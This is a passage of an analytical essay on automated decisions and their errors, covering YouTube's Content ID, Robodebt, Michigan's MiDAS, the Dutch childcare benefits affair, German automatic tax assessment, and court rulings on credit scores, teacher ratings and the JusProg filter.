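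The fifteen-second limit is arbitrary, since a ten-second excerpt can infringe copyright and a two-minute one can be a legitimate quotation. But software can reliably count seconds, and it can't reliably recognise a quotation. The limit determines only whether an upload stays online while its lawfulness is disputed.

The rule also changes who has to complain. Under Content ID, the uploader must notice a mistake and contest it, whereas under the German presumption the rights holder must do so. Rights holders usually have more money, better lawyers and software that lists the matches. If they rarely complained about the excerpts that stayed online, that would suggest the excerpts did little harm. It is less safe to infer from uploaders' silence that Content ID's claims are right. The rate of complaints from rights holders would still not be an error rate, because a label may ignore infringements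 that cost it almost nothing.

### Dispute bodies outside the platforms

Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can ask an independent dispute body, certified by a national regulator, to review a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or restrict advertising income. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

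The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This success rate is lower than YouTube's 67%, but it is better evidence about the merits of each case because an outsider, rather than the claimant, usually made the judgment. Some of the reversals may be weaker evidence, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, decides for the user by default if the platform does not send it the disputed content.

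Like YouTube's figure, the 52% is not an error rate. Users chose which decisions to contest, and the 1,800 disputes are a tiny and probably unusual fraction of the decisions that three very large platforms make in six months. The disputes also cover every kind of moderation, with no separate figure for copyright. The bodies could produce a better figure at little cost if regulators paid them to review a few hundred randomly chosen decisions alongside the disputes that users bring.

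### The case for filters and the case against them

Rights holders' strongest argument for filters is that they cannot police YouTube by hand. Users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. Without a filter, a songwriter would have to find each copy, request its removal, and do the same whenever someone uploaded it again. Content ID also gives rights holders a reason to leave videos up, because they can earn money from them. It had paid them more than $12 billion by December 2024, and in 2025 they chose to monetise over 90% of claims. As a result, many fans can use songs that labels might otherwise have had removed.

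YouTube also argues that restricting access to its copyright tools keeps abuse down. Anyone can use its public removal form, and in late 2023 its reviewers judged that 6.17% of the videos requested for removal through the form were targets of likely false ownership claims. The rate was 0.96% for the Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of a creator's videos, and 0.00% for a form reserved for frequent users. These rates are reasonable evidence that vetting helps, but they don't measure abuse of Content ID, whose claims take effect without a reviewer reading them first.

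The revenue is good evidence that the filter benefits the people who are paid, but given the claims on Haydn, it is weaker evidence that the right people are paid. EFF, the American digital rights group, also objects to treating heavy use of the system as proof that it works. Video creators cannot easily leave YouTube, because no other platform offers a comparable audience. EFF argues in a white paper that a legal duty to filter would strengthen YouTube's position further, since no competitor could afford a similar system and its associated payments.

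Users' evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In October 2026, the company Media Nov Records claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, gave the channel a strike and rejected two appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). When a reporter from 404 Media wrote to the company, it withdrew the claim within minutes, saying the video had earned no revenue and received no views, although it had 125,000 views.

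This removal request came from an automated tool that the company sells, so it did not go through Content ID's first dispute stage. But it shows how misleading an appeal record can be. Until the reporter intervened, the case would have counted as a removal that survived two appeals, and anyone reading the statistics would reasonably have assumed the removal was correct.

Going public works for some creators, but it favours people with an audience or a journalist's attention, much as *Balatro* had publishers willing to appeal its age rating. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studied 135 videos in which creators complained about copyright enforcement, and describes such complaints as one of the main ways creators challenge the platform's power. Even a much larger set of these videos could not show how common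 wrong claims are among 2.5 billion.

Individual cases show what kinds of error occur, and they agree with the upload tests. In 2018, a music professor named Kaiser received a claim within three minutes of posting a video with copyright-free music in the background, and then more claims for recordings of Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* reported. Five years later, Arnórsson and colleagues found the same problem in 359 of 790 uploads, so it is not new and affects more than a few people.

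The two sides' interests conflict most directly over access to Content ID. Small labels need wider access because the system misses so many of their recordings, but wider access would also let in more people who claim music they don't own. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest letting small labels use the matching software to find copies of their songs, but requiring a stricter check of their rights before they can block a video or collect the video's revenue. False claimants could still search for other people's videos, but could not automatically take them down or profit from them.

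## Official inquiries into automated tax and benefit decisions

YouTube's dispute records show how often people objected to its filter, but not what staff knew about its mistakes. Inquiries into government programs can establish what caused a failure and who knew about it, because some can question officials under oath and read their emails. They reveal little about how common such failures are, since governments usually set up an inquiry only after a disaster. Most of the other automated systems that Australian agencies run have never had a royal commission, so it is unclear whether failures like Robodebt are common or rare.

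Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS system and the Dutch childcare benefits affair each harmed tens of thousands of people or more. Software played a part in all three, but its share of the blame differs a lot.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office's records showed what employers had paid someone over a year. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used these records to look for people who had understated their earnings.

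The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's annual employment income evenly across the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked for evidence to explain the difference. Anyone who did not provide it received a demand for repayment.

Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. The restaurant then closes, and the kitchen hand lives on benefits of $500 a fortnight until June. For simplicity, assume that a person on benefits can earn $100 a fortnight without any reduction, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

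| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment adds up to $5,850, although the kitchen hand owes nothing. The tax office's total of $26,000, the kitchen hand's report of no earnings after December and the software's arithmetic are all correct. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that the kitchen hand earned the same amount every fortnight.

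That assumption is reasonable for someone with a steady salary, but such people seldom need benefits, so the method worked worst for the people it was used on. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explains on Austaxpolicy that the assumption was especially unlikely to hold for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The department had evidence of this before the launch. In 2014, its analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report by the Attorney-General's Department (2023). The 95% includes small differences, so it doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. Even so, averaging should not have replaced manual calculation when the two almost never gave the same amount.

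Most of the public argument was about a different figure. In early 2017, the department said about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The 80% did not measure accuracy either, because if the kitchen hand had ignored the letter, the resulting $5,850 debt would have been counted in it.

### Silence as proof

Before Robodebt, officials used income averaging relatively seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the income had been regular. Robodebt averaged a person's income if the person failed to answer. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented people in court challenges to the scheme, argued that the calculation used income over a financial year, "an irrelevant and arbitrary period", to determine entitlements that the law measured by the fortnight.

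Disproving a debt could be very hard. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from five or more years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not even respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than was assumed in the budget planning. Some had probably moved house, and others may not have understood what the department wanted. The department should have realised from the pilot that most of its results would depend on averaging. In the scheme's last three financial years, it used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of the debts.

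More human involvement would not have solved this, because the averaging formula was unlawful even when officials applied it by hand. Staff used averaging in a manual version of the program that started in July 2015, a year before the online system went live. In early 2017, the minister responsible added a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt.

Automation let the department apply the formula on a huge scale. It planned to work through about 860,000 discrepancies, and having staff investigate each one properly would have been very expensive. According to Justice Beach's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

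The government also lost money. It had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion but saved an estimated $406 million, and it spent $971 million on running the scheme and winding it up. It lost money partly because the online system failed so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer people's questions.

### What the officials knew

The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that debts derived from averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a briefing which noted that the proposal would need a change in the law. The submission that reached a cabinet committee in March no longer mentioned averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

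The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared, and that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had set out to mislead cabinet.

An investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. During the investigation, Social Services obtained a second in-house legal opinion, which accepted averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that this opinion was wrong and that the lawyer had written it under pressure. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process.

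In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law. For the next two years, both departments cited the report whenever anyone questioned the scheme. The review did more harm than good because it relied on what the departments chose to disclose and gave them an independent endorsement to quote.

Some recipients appealed successfully. In March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but kept raising debts against other people in the same way. First-instance rulings were not readily available to the public, so other recipients had little chance of learning of the case. The Royal Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

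People could appeal Robodebt decisions, and the appeals sometimes produced the right answer. But nobody was obliged to change the formula when someone won. If a system decides many cases by one rule, a person who wins an appeal has usually found a mistake that affects thousands of other decisions.

Later warnings had no more effect. In 2018, an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that would have caused serious trouble for the scheme. The department paid for the opinion but never had it finalised. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, Human Services recalculated it within five days. The Royal Commission saw this as part of a strategy to avoid a ruling on averaging. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that this was unlawful.

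The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which questioned all six and heard more than 40 witnesses in total. In its March 2026 report, the Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

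### Compensation and reform in Australia

The government cancelled the Robodebt debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. It did this without working out what each person owed, so nobody knows how many of the 433,000 people had been overpaid. This was fairer to the recipients, but it means that Robodebt has no proper error rate, even though it is one of the most thoroughly investigated failures of its kind.

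A class action settlement in 2021 added about $112 million. The Royal Commission later made thousands of documents public, and some of them supported a much more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026, the Federal Court set aside the first settlement and approved another. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million (The New Daily, 2026).

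Most claimants from whom the government recovered money can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without further proof. Those who never paid can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires evidence of their losses. According to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page by Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, when some of the debts will be more than twelve years old.

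People had to respond to a notice to benefit from the settlement, a milder form of what the scheme had required. The number who registered is less than a third of the number who received unlawful debts. One group member objected that many of those affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register, particularly as the first settlement had not required it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The government has carried out those on legal advice in cabinet submissions and on cooperation with the Ombudsman, which should make it harder to hide an unlawful scheme. Two recommendations dealt directly with automation. One proposed a general legal framework, with a clear path to review and published business rules that independent experts could examine. The other proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

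Both asked the government only to consider the idea. The government accepted the recommendation to consider a framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In April 2026, an opinion article in The New Daily complained that neither the framework nor the audit body existed. Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member, judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes.

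### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) from October 2013 to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. These fraud findings were more serious accusations than the claims under Robodebt that people owed money.

The system looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. People who later sued the state said the system spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't give a satisfactory answer in time, the software could issue a finding of fraud without an official looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the agency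 could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two sets of figures cannot establish. The claimant may have misread a question, or the employer may have entered the wrong week. At best, the agency could have used the data to decide whom to ask. Even a perfect match of wage records would not have made the fraud findings reliable, so the classifier itself was at fault in a way that Robodebt's arithmetic was not.

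Unlike Australia, Michigan then decided the cases again. The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by August 2015. The agency reviewed 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) described the 93% as the error rate for the computer system's determinations.

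The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the remaining cases, in which staff had apparently played some part. By May 2017, it had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it reviewed that year and confirmed the rest, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the same rate held for all the remaining cases, about 36,000 of the 53,633 fraud findings, or two thirds, were wrong.

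Human involvement probably helped reduce errors, but it may not explain why the error rate was half as high, because staff may have handled cases in which the evidence of fraud was stronger from the start. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the agency's accusations were wrong, so these cases are a poor standard for human judgment. A wrong accusation here means that the person did not commit fraud, though they may still have received too much money by mistake.

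Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that an earlier state audit found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, and it treats the other 92% as an error rate. Appeal results are normally as poor an estimate of accuracy as YouTube's dispute figures, because people choose which decisions to appeal. This one was very close to the 93% from the later review because almost every decision was wrong, so it made little difference which ones people appealed.

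Few of the accused were in a position to appeal. The state's auditor general found in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17 (2016). Some people missed the appeal deadline because the notices were inadequate. Those who discovered the accusation through a smaller pay cheque could be too late to contest it in the ordinary way.

In August 2017, after reviewing its fraud determinations, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Refunds do not compensate people for losing a home or going bankrupt. In October 2022, about seven years after the period the review covered, the state announced a $20 million settlement of a class action over the seizures.

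The agency had promised in 2015 that employees would check the system's findings, but this proved difficult during the pandemic. From January 2020 to early December 2022, the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. But about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open at the end of that period, and in nearly 80% of them the agency had not paid the claims. A delay is less harmful than a false accusation, but a person without a job may not be able to wait a year for payment. An agency that restores human review therefore needs enough staff to review cases promptly.

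### The Dutch risk model and the Dutch rules

In the Netherlands, software played a smaller part in the decisions, but the results were at least as bad. The tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A discriminatory algorithm was involved, but accounts that focus on it leave out most of what happened.

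The tax office used a model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The tax office admitted to singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny as dual nationals (DutchNews, 2021). Officials also chose families without using the model, for instance by investigating a childcare agency and then all of its customers.

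After the selection, the outcome depended on the rules and the people who applied them. DutchNews (2023) reports that officials assumed fraud when parents made minor mistakes in their paperwork, such as sending a document late. The tax office read the law as requiring these parents to repay everything. For example, a family that received €10,000 for a year of childcare and could not prove that it had paid €200 of its own contribution would owe the full €10,000. A proportionate rule might have cost the family a few hundred euros.

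The model influenced which families suffered, but how much they suffered depended mostly on the rule. If the tax office had picked families by lottery, dual nationals would no longer have been picked more often, but every family with a €200 mistake would still have lost €10,000. If it had kept the model and applied a proportionate rule, the checks would still have been discriminatory, but a mistake would have cost the family a few hundred euros.

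*Blind voor mens en recht*, the report of an official inquiry by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, was presented in February 2024. It concludes first that wrong choices in the design and application of legislation laid the basis for much of the misery, and second that the state treated people who had made a small mistake as fraudsters.

A biased model can do harm by producing evidence that seems to justify its choice of whom to check. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 5% of the families in each have made a mistake. If officials check 20% of the first group and 4% of the second, they will find about 100 mistakes in the first and 20 in the second. Anyone who looks only at those totals will think the first group is five times as risky, and a model trained on those results will select it even more often. Checking some families at random would show that both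 groups make mistakes at the same rate.

Wrongly selecting a file in triage wastes only an official's time if the examination is fair. But Dutch parents whose files were selected faced a rule that could ruin them over any missing receipt, so the decision to examine a file mattered almost as much as the decision about the benefit.

Dutch parents could go to court, but for years the courts mostly accepted the tax office's harsh reading of the law. The highest administrative court changed its position only in October 2019. The committee concluded that the judiciary had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal had recognised that averaging was wrong, but the department kept using it.

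The Dutch government offered recognised victims a standard payment of €30,000, with further compensation for those who had lost more, and has been working through the claims ever since. Reform has mostly concerned the law rather than the software. When the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, debated the cabinet's response to the inquiry, automation was one topic on a long list that included objection periods, hardship rules and a constitutional court, which is about the right emphasis given what the committee found.

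### Automated tax assessment in Germany

German tax offices have let software decide what people owe since 2017 without a scandal comparable to the cases above. Under § 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, they may assess a person's tax entirely by machine unless something in the case calls for an official. The law treats the office's decision as made when the machine processing ends, so the assessment is legally the office's own act even though nobody there has read the return.

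A taxpayer files a return, and employers, pension funds and health insurers send their own figures. Software compares the data and runs the return through risk filters. A return with an unusually large deduction, for example, may go to an official. If no filter stops the return, the software calculates the tax and issues the assessment.

The law requires tax offices that use these filters to select enough cases at random for a full examination by an official. Officials must examine every case the filters flag, and they must also be able to select others on their own initiative. The tax authorities must regularly review whether the filters are achieving their purpose. Random selection would have been a useful protection in the Netherlands, because it lets officials see returns that the filters do not flag.

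A taxpayer can also bring in an official before the decision. The return must have a field for information the taxpayer thinks needs human attention. A musician might deduct the rent for a rehearsal room and use the field to explain that the room also serves as a home office. The explanation is a reason for an official to handle the case, at least on that point. The software only has to detect whether the field is filled in, which is much easier than recognising an unusual case.

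The rule also fits the data better than it did in Australia. German income tax depends on income for the whole year, which is the figure the employer reports, so the software doesn't have to estimate anything by averaging. The kitchen hand who earned everything between July and December would pay tax on €26,000, the same as someone who earned that amount evenly over the year.

Silence can also be less dangerous. A German taxpayer who adds nothing to the return is normally assessed on the figures in it. Data from employers and insurers count as the taxpayer's own statements unless the taxpayer enters something different, so someone who doesn't notice an error in them may pay too much. But the taxpayer receives an assessment and has a month to object free of charge, and the tax office must then examine the whole case again. The tax is usually still due in the meantime, and the new result can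 be worse for the taxpayer, although the office must give a warning first.

The lack of a scandal is only weak evidence that the assessments are accurate. A missed deduction of €150 will seldom make the news, and the taxpayer may never discover it. The filters are probably better at catching excessive deductions than forgotten ones, since a return with a missing deduction looks ordinary. Taxpayers are also a broader group than benefit recipients. Many have savings, which would limit the damage from the same mistake, or a tax adviser, who would be more likely to spot it.

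Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the law forbids publishing details of the filters if that could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since many taxpayers would claim €999 if they knew that the software passed every deduction below €1,000. But the secrecy conflicts with the Australian Royal Commission's recommendation that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms, and it could hide a nationality factor like the Dutch one for years. An independent auditor with confidential access could examine the filters without revealing the thresholds to taxpayers. The auditor could also publish the results of the random checks, which would show how often the automatic assessments are wrong without revealing anything about the filters.

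## Court rulings on who answers for an automated decision

German law treats an automatic tax assessment as the tax office's own act. Australian judges had no such rule in 2018, when they had to determine whether a computer-generated letter from the Australian tax office contained a decision.

### Can there be a decision if nobody made one?

Joseph Pintarich had filed four tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014, an officer in Hobart typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter that the officer had not read. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich used the letter to get a loan from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later called the letter a mistake and waived only a very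 small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges agreed that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it through an outward act. The officer had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had not yet considered the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. Because he had reached no conclusion about the interest, the letter was not a decision to waive it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

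Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the case to an official signing a dictated letter unread, with a typing error in it, and said the official would not be allowed to disown the letter later. Kerr also argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because agencies already used software to make bulk decisions that involved a person only on review.

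The majority admitted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, and he was probably right. An agency that sends letters from hundreds of templates will sometimes send one that no official intended, and recipients can't tell which letters those are.

The ruling is narrower than it first appears. The majority accepted that its definition of a decision might not suit every legal question, and a person did start the process that produced the letter. The tax office argued that it had made no decision, although it would have been more natural to argue that it had made a flawed one and was entitled to replace it. The judges did not decide whether the letter was a binding contract or a promise Pintarich was entitled to rely on, because he raised both arguments too late.

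The majority's definition could also harm an agency. If software issues a demand for money and no official has reached a conclusion, the recipient could argue that there is no valid decision to obey. But the recipient may also have no decision to challenge, since Australia's main statute on judicial review gives people a right to contest decisions. The article *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

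Parliament can avoid the problem by deeming the output to be an agency's own decision, as it did for approved rating tools. Kerr cited another example, section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act. Under such a rule, a person who objects knows whom to challenge, but the agency also becomes responsible for the software's mistakes. If the rule had covered Pintarich's letter, he would probably have won, and the public would have lost about $318,000 because of a faulty template. A deeming rule therefore needs a correction procedure, such as the Classification Board's power to revoke a tool's rating. The procedure should also protect people who have already acted on the mistake, as Pintarich and his bank had.

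### Who decides when one company scores and another acts on the score?

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

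The argument mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article applies if three conditions are met:

- There is a decision about a person.
- Its only basis is automated processing.
- It has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similarly significant degree.

The CJEU (2023) held that the credit agency SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

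The strongest reason for the ruling is that it puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything. The bank would have to explain the refusal but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling also threatened SCHUFA's business. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to involve a human, present their view and contest the outcome. The only German statute that might have authorised the scores regulates their use, and the referring court doubted that it covered their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but added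 that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if the statute was incompatible with EU law.

"Draws strongly" is a vague test. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a low score, while another refuses 60% of them after looking at their payslips and savings. SCHUFA calculates the same number for both banks, yet it may be making the decision only for the first. Even a 98% refusal rate doesn't prove that the bank relies on the score, since people with low scores often have other debts that would worry any lender. A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, whose finances are nearly identical. If refusals jump from 20% to 95% at the cut-off, the bank is deciding by the score.

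British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Brexit, and since February 2026 British law has mostly replaced the general prohibition with safeguards. If a British court did treat a score as a decision, the scoring company would mainly have to offer those safeguards, whereas a company in the EU would first have to qualify for an exception to the prohibition. Neither version of data protection law helps a games studio that objects to an automated rating, because it protects people, not companies or their products.

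### What explanation does the scorer owe?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

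The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. In a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, the judgment also requires the explanation to be concise and easily accessible.

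Suppose the company tells a customer that she would have passed without an unpaid bill from 2021. If she had already paid that bill, she has found the error. But a score with 30 inputs allows many such statements, and the company chooses which one to give. It could truthfully say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for ten years, but that would help her little. If a language model makes the decision, the company could change one fact and run the case again. But rewording the case can also change the label, so a different result would not prove that the fact had mattered.

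A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA had hoped to do. If it wants to withhold the information, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A national law may not automatically exclude access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Teachers in Houston had a harder problem, because their scores also depended on other people's data. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated many of them with software from SAS, which compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average. The software divided the result by its margin of statistical error and used this score to sort teachers into five groups. A teacher who scored −2.01 fell into the lowest group and one who scored −1.99 did not, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two.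 The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access than a teacher would get. To correct a mistake in one score, the district would have had to pay SAS to recalculate all of them, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

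In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this procedure was unconstitutional. The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests won because their samples no longer existed and could not be retested. The Houston district argued that a score was only one factor in a dismissal hearing, much as SCHUFA had argued that the bank decided. The judge did not believe this, given the district's target. But he would not have forced SAS to publish its code. He wrote that if secret scores deny teachers a fair hearing, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

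The same judge dismissed the claim that the scores were such a poor measure that using them was irrational. The constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and the teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores correlate with students' progress on tests. The teachers were therefore entitled to check the calculation for errors, but had no right to a good scoring method. That standard would do little against a scheme like Robodebt, which applied correct arithmetic to a false assumption.

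The case never went to trial. In October 2017, the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Other courts don't have to follow the opinion, but it shows that a buyer can have to stop using a tool because its supplier won't let anyone check the results.

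European and American judges thus asked for different things. The Austrian customer is entitled to an explanation she can understand, even if she can't recalculate her score. The Houston teachers needed a way to verify their scores, which for most of them would have meant hiring an expert. An explanation is more useful for challenging errors in a person's own data, while recalculation can also reveal a programming error or a mistake in somebody else's data.

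### The JusProg dispute

Unlike these cases, the dispute over JusProg tested an approved self-regulation body, because such a body had approved software and the public supervisor tried to undo the approval.

JusProg is a filter program for children's devices. Parents set an age, and the program checks in the background whether each website is suitable for that age. Ukrow (2019) explains in *KJM invalidates FSM's assessment of "JusProg" youth protection system* that the program blocks websites it doesn't recognise if the age is set below 12, and shows them if it is set to 12 or above.

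The approval mattered more to website providers than to parents. Under the German states' media treaty, a provider whose content could harm children of certain ages must normally keep those children away from it. The provider can restrict the content to late hours, put it behind a technical barrier such as an age check, or attach an age label that an approved filter program can read. The label is presumably by far the cheapest option, and it fulfils the duty even if the child's device has no filter.

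The FSM, a counterpart to USK for online services, assesses such programs. It found JusProg suitable in early 2019. It had never approved any other program, so every provider that relied on a label depended on JusProg for legal protection.

On 15 May 2019, the KJM unanimously declared the approval void with immediate effect. It explained its reasons in *Beurteilung der FSM zur Eignung von „JusProg“ als Jugendschutzprogramm ist unwirksam* (2019). The program worked only in Chrome on Windows computers, while children mostly used mobile devices that could not read the labels. Providers nevertheless had full protection. In the KJM's view, a suitable program had to work across platforms and devices, and the FSM had exceeded its margin of judgment by ignoring this. Parents could continue to use JusProg, but providers now needed time limits or other barriers.

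A calculation with invented figures shows why the KJM's concern was reasonable. Suppose that 10% of the unsuitable pages children come across are viewed in Chrome on a Windows computer, that half of those computers have the program, and that it blocks 90% of the unsuitable pages it encounters. The program then stops only 4.5% of the unsuitable pages children come across, although its sensitivity in a laboratory test would still be 90%.

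The FSM sued on 31 May and asked for interim protection, which the Berlin Administrative Court granted on 28 August. *Administrative Court suspends KJM decision on 'JusProg' youth protection system* (Henrich, 2019) reports the court's finding that the treaty requires a program to provide access by age group, recognise content as well as the state of the art allows, and be easy for users to operate by themselves. The treaty does not require a program to run on more than one operating system. The court therefore found that the FSM had stayed within its margin and that the KJM's decision was unlawful.

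The order was provisional and left the final ruling to the main proceedings. Until then, JusProg counted as approved again and the providers kept their protection (Medienanstalt Rheinland-Pfalz, *Factsheet JusProg Eilentscheidung*, 2019). The KJM's chairman complained that providers kept their full legal privileges although children had no effective protection, and that even the court had noticed the discrepancy.

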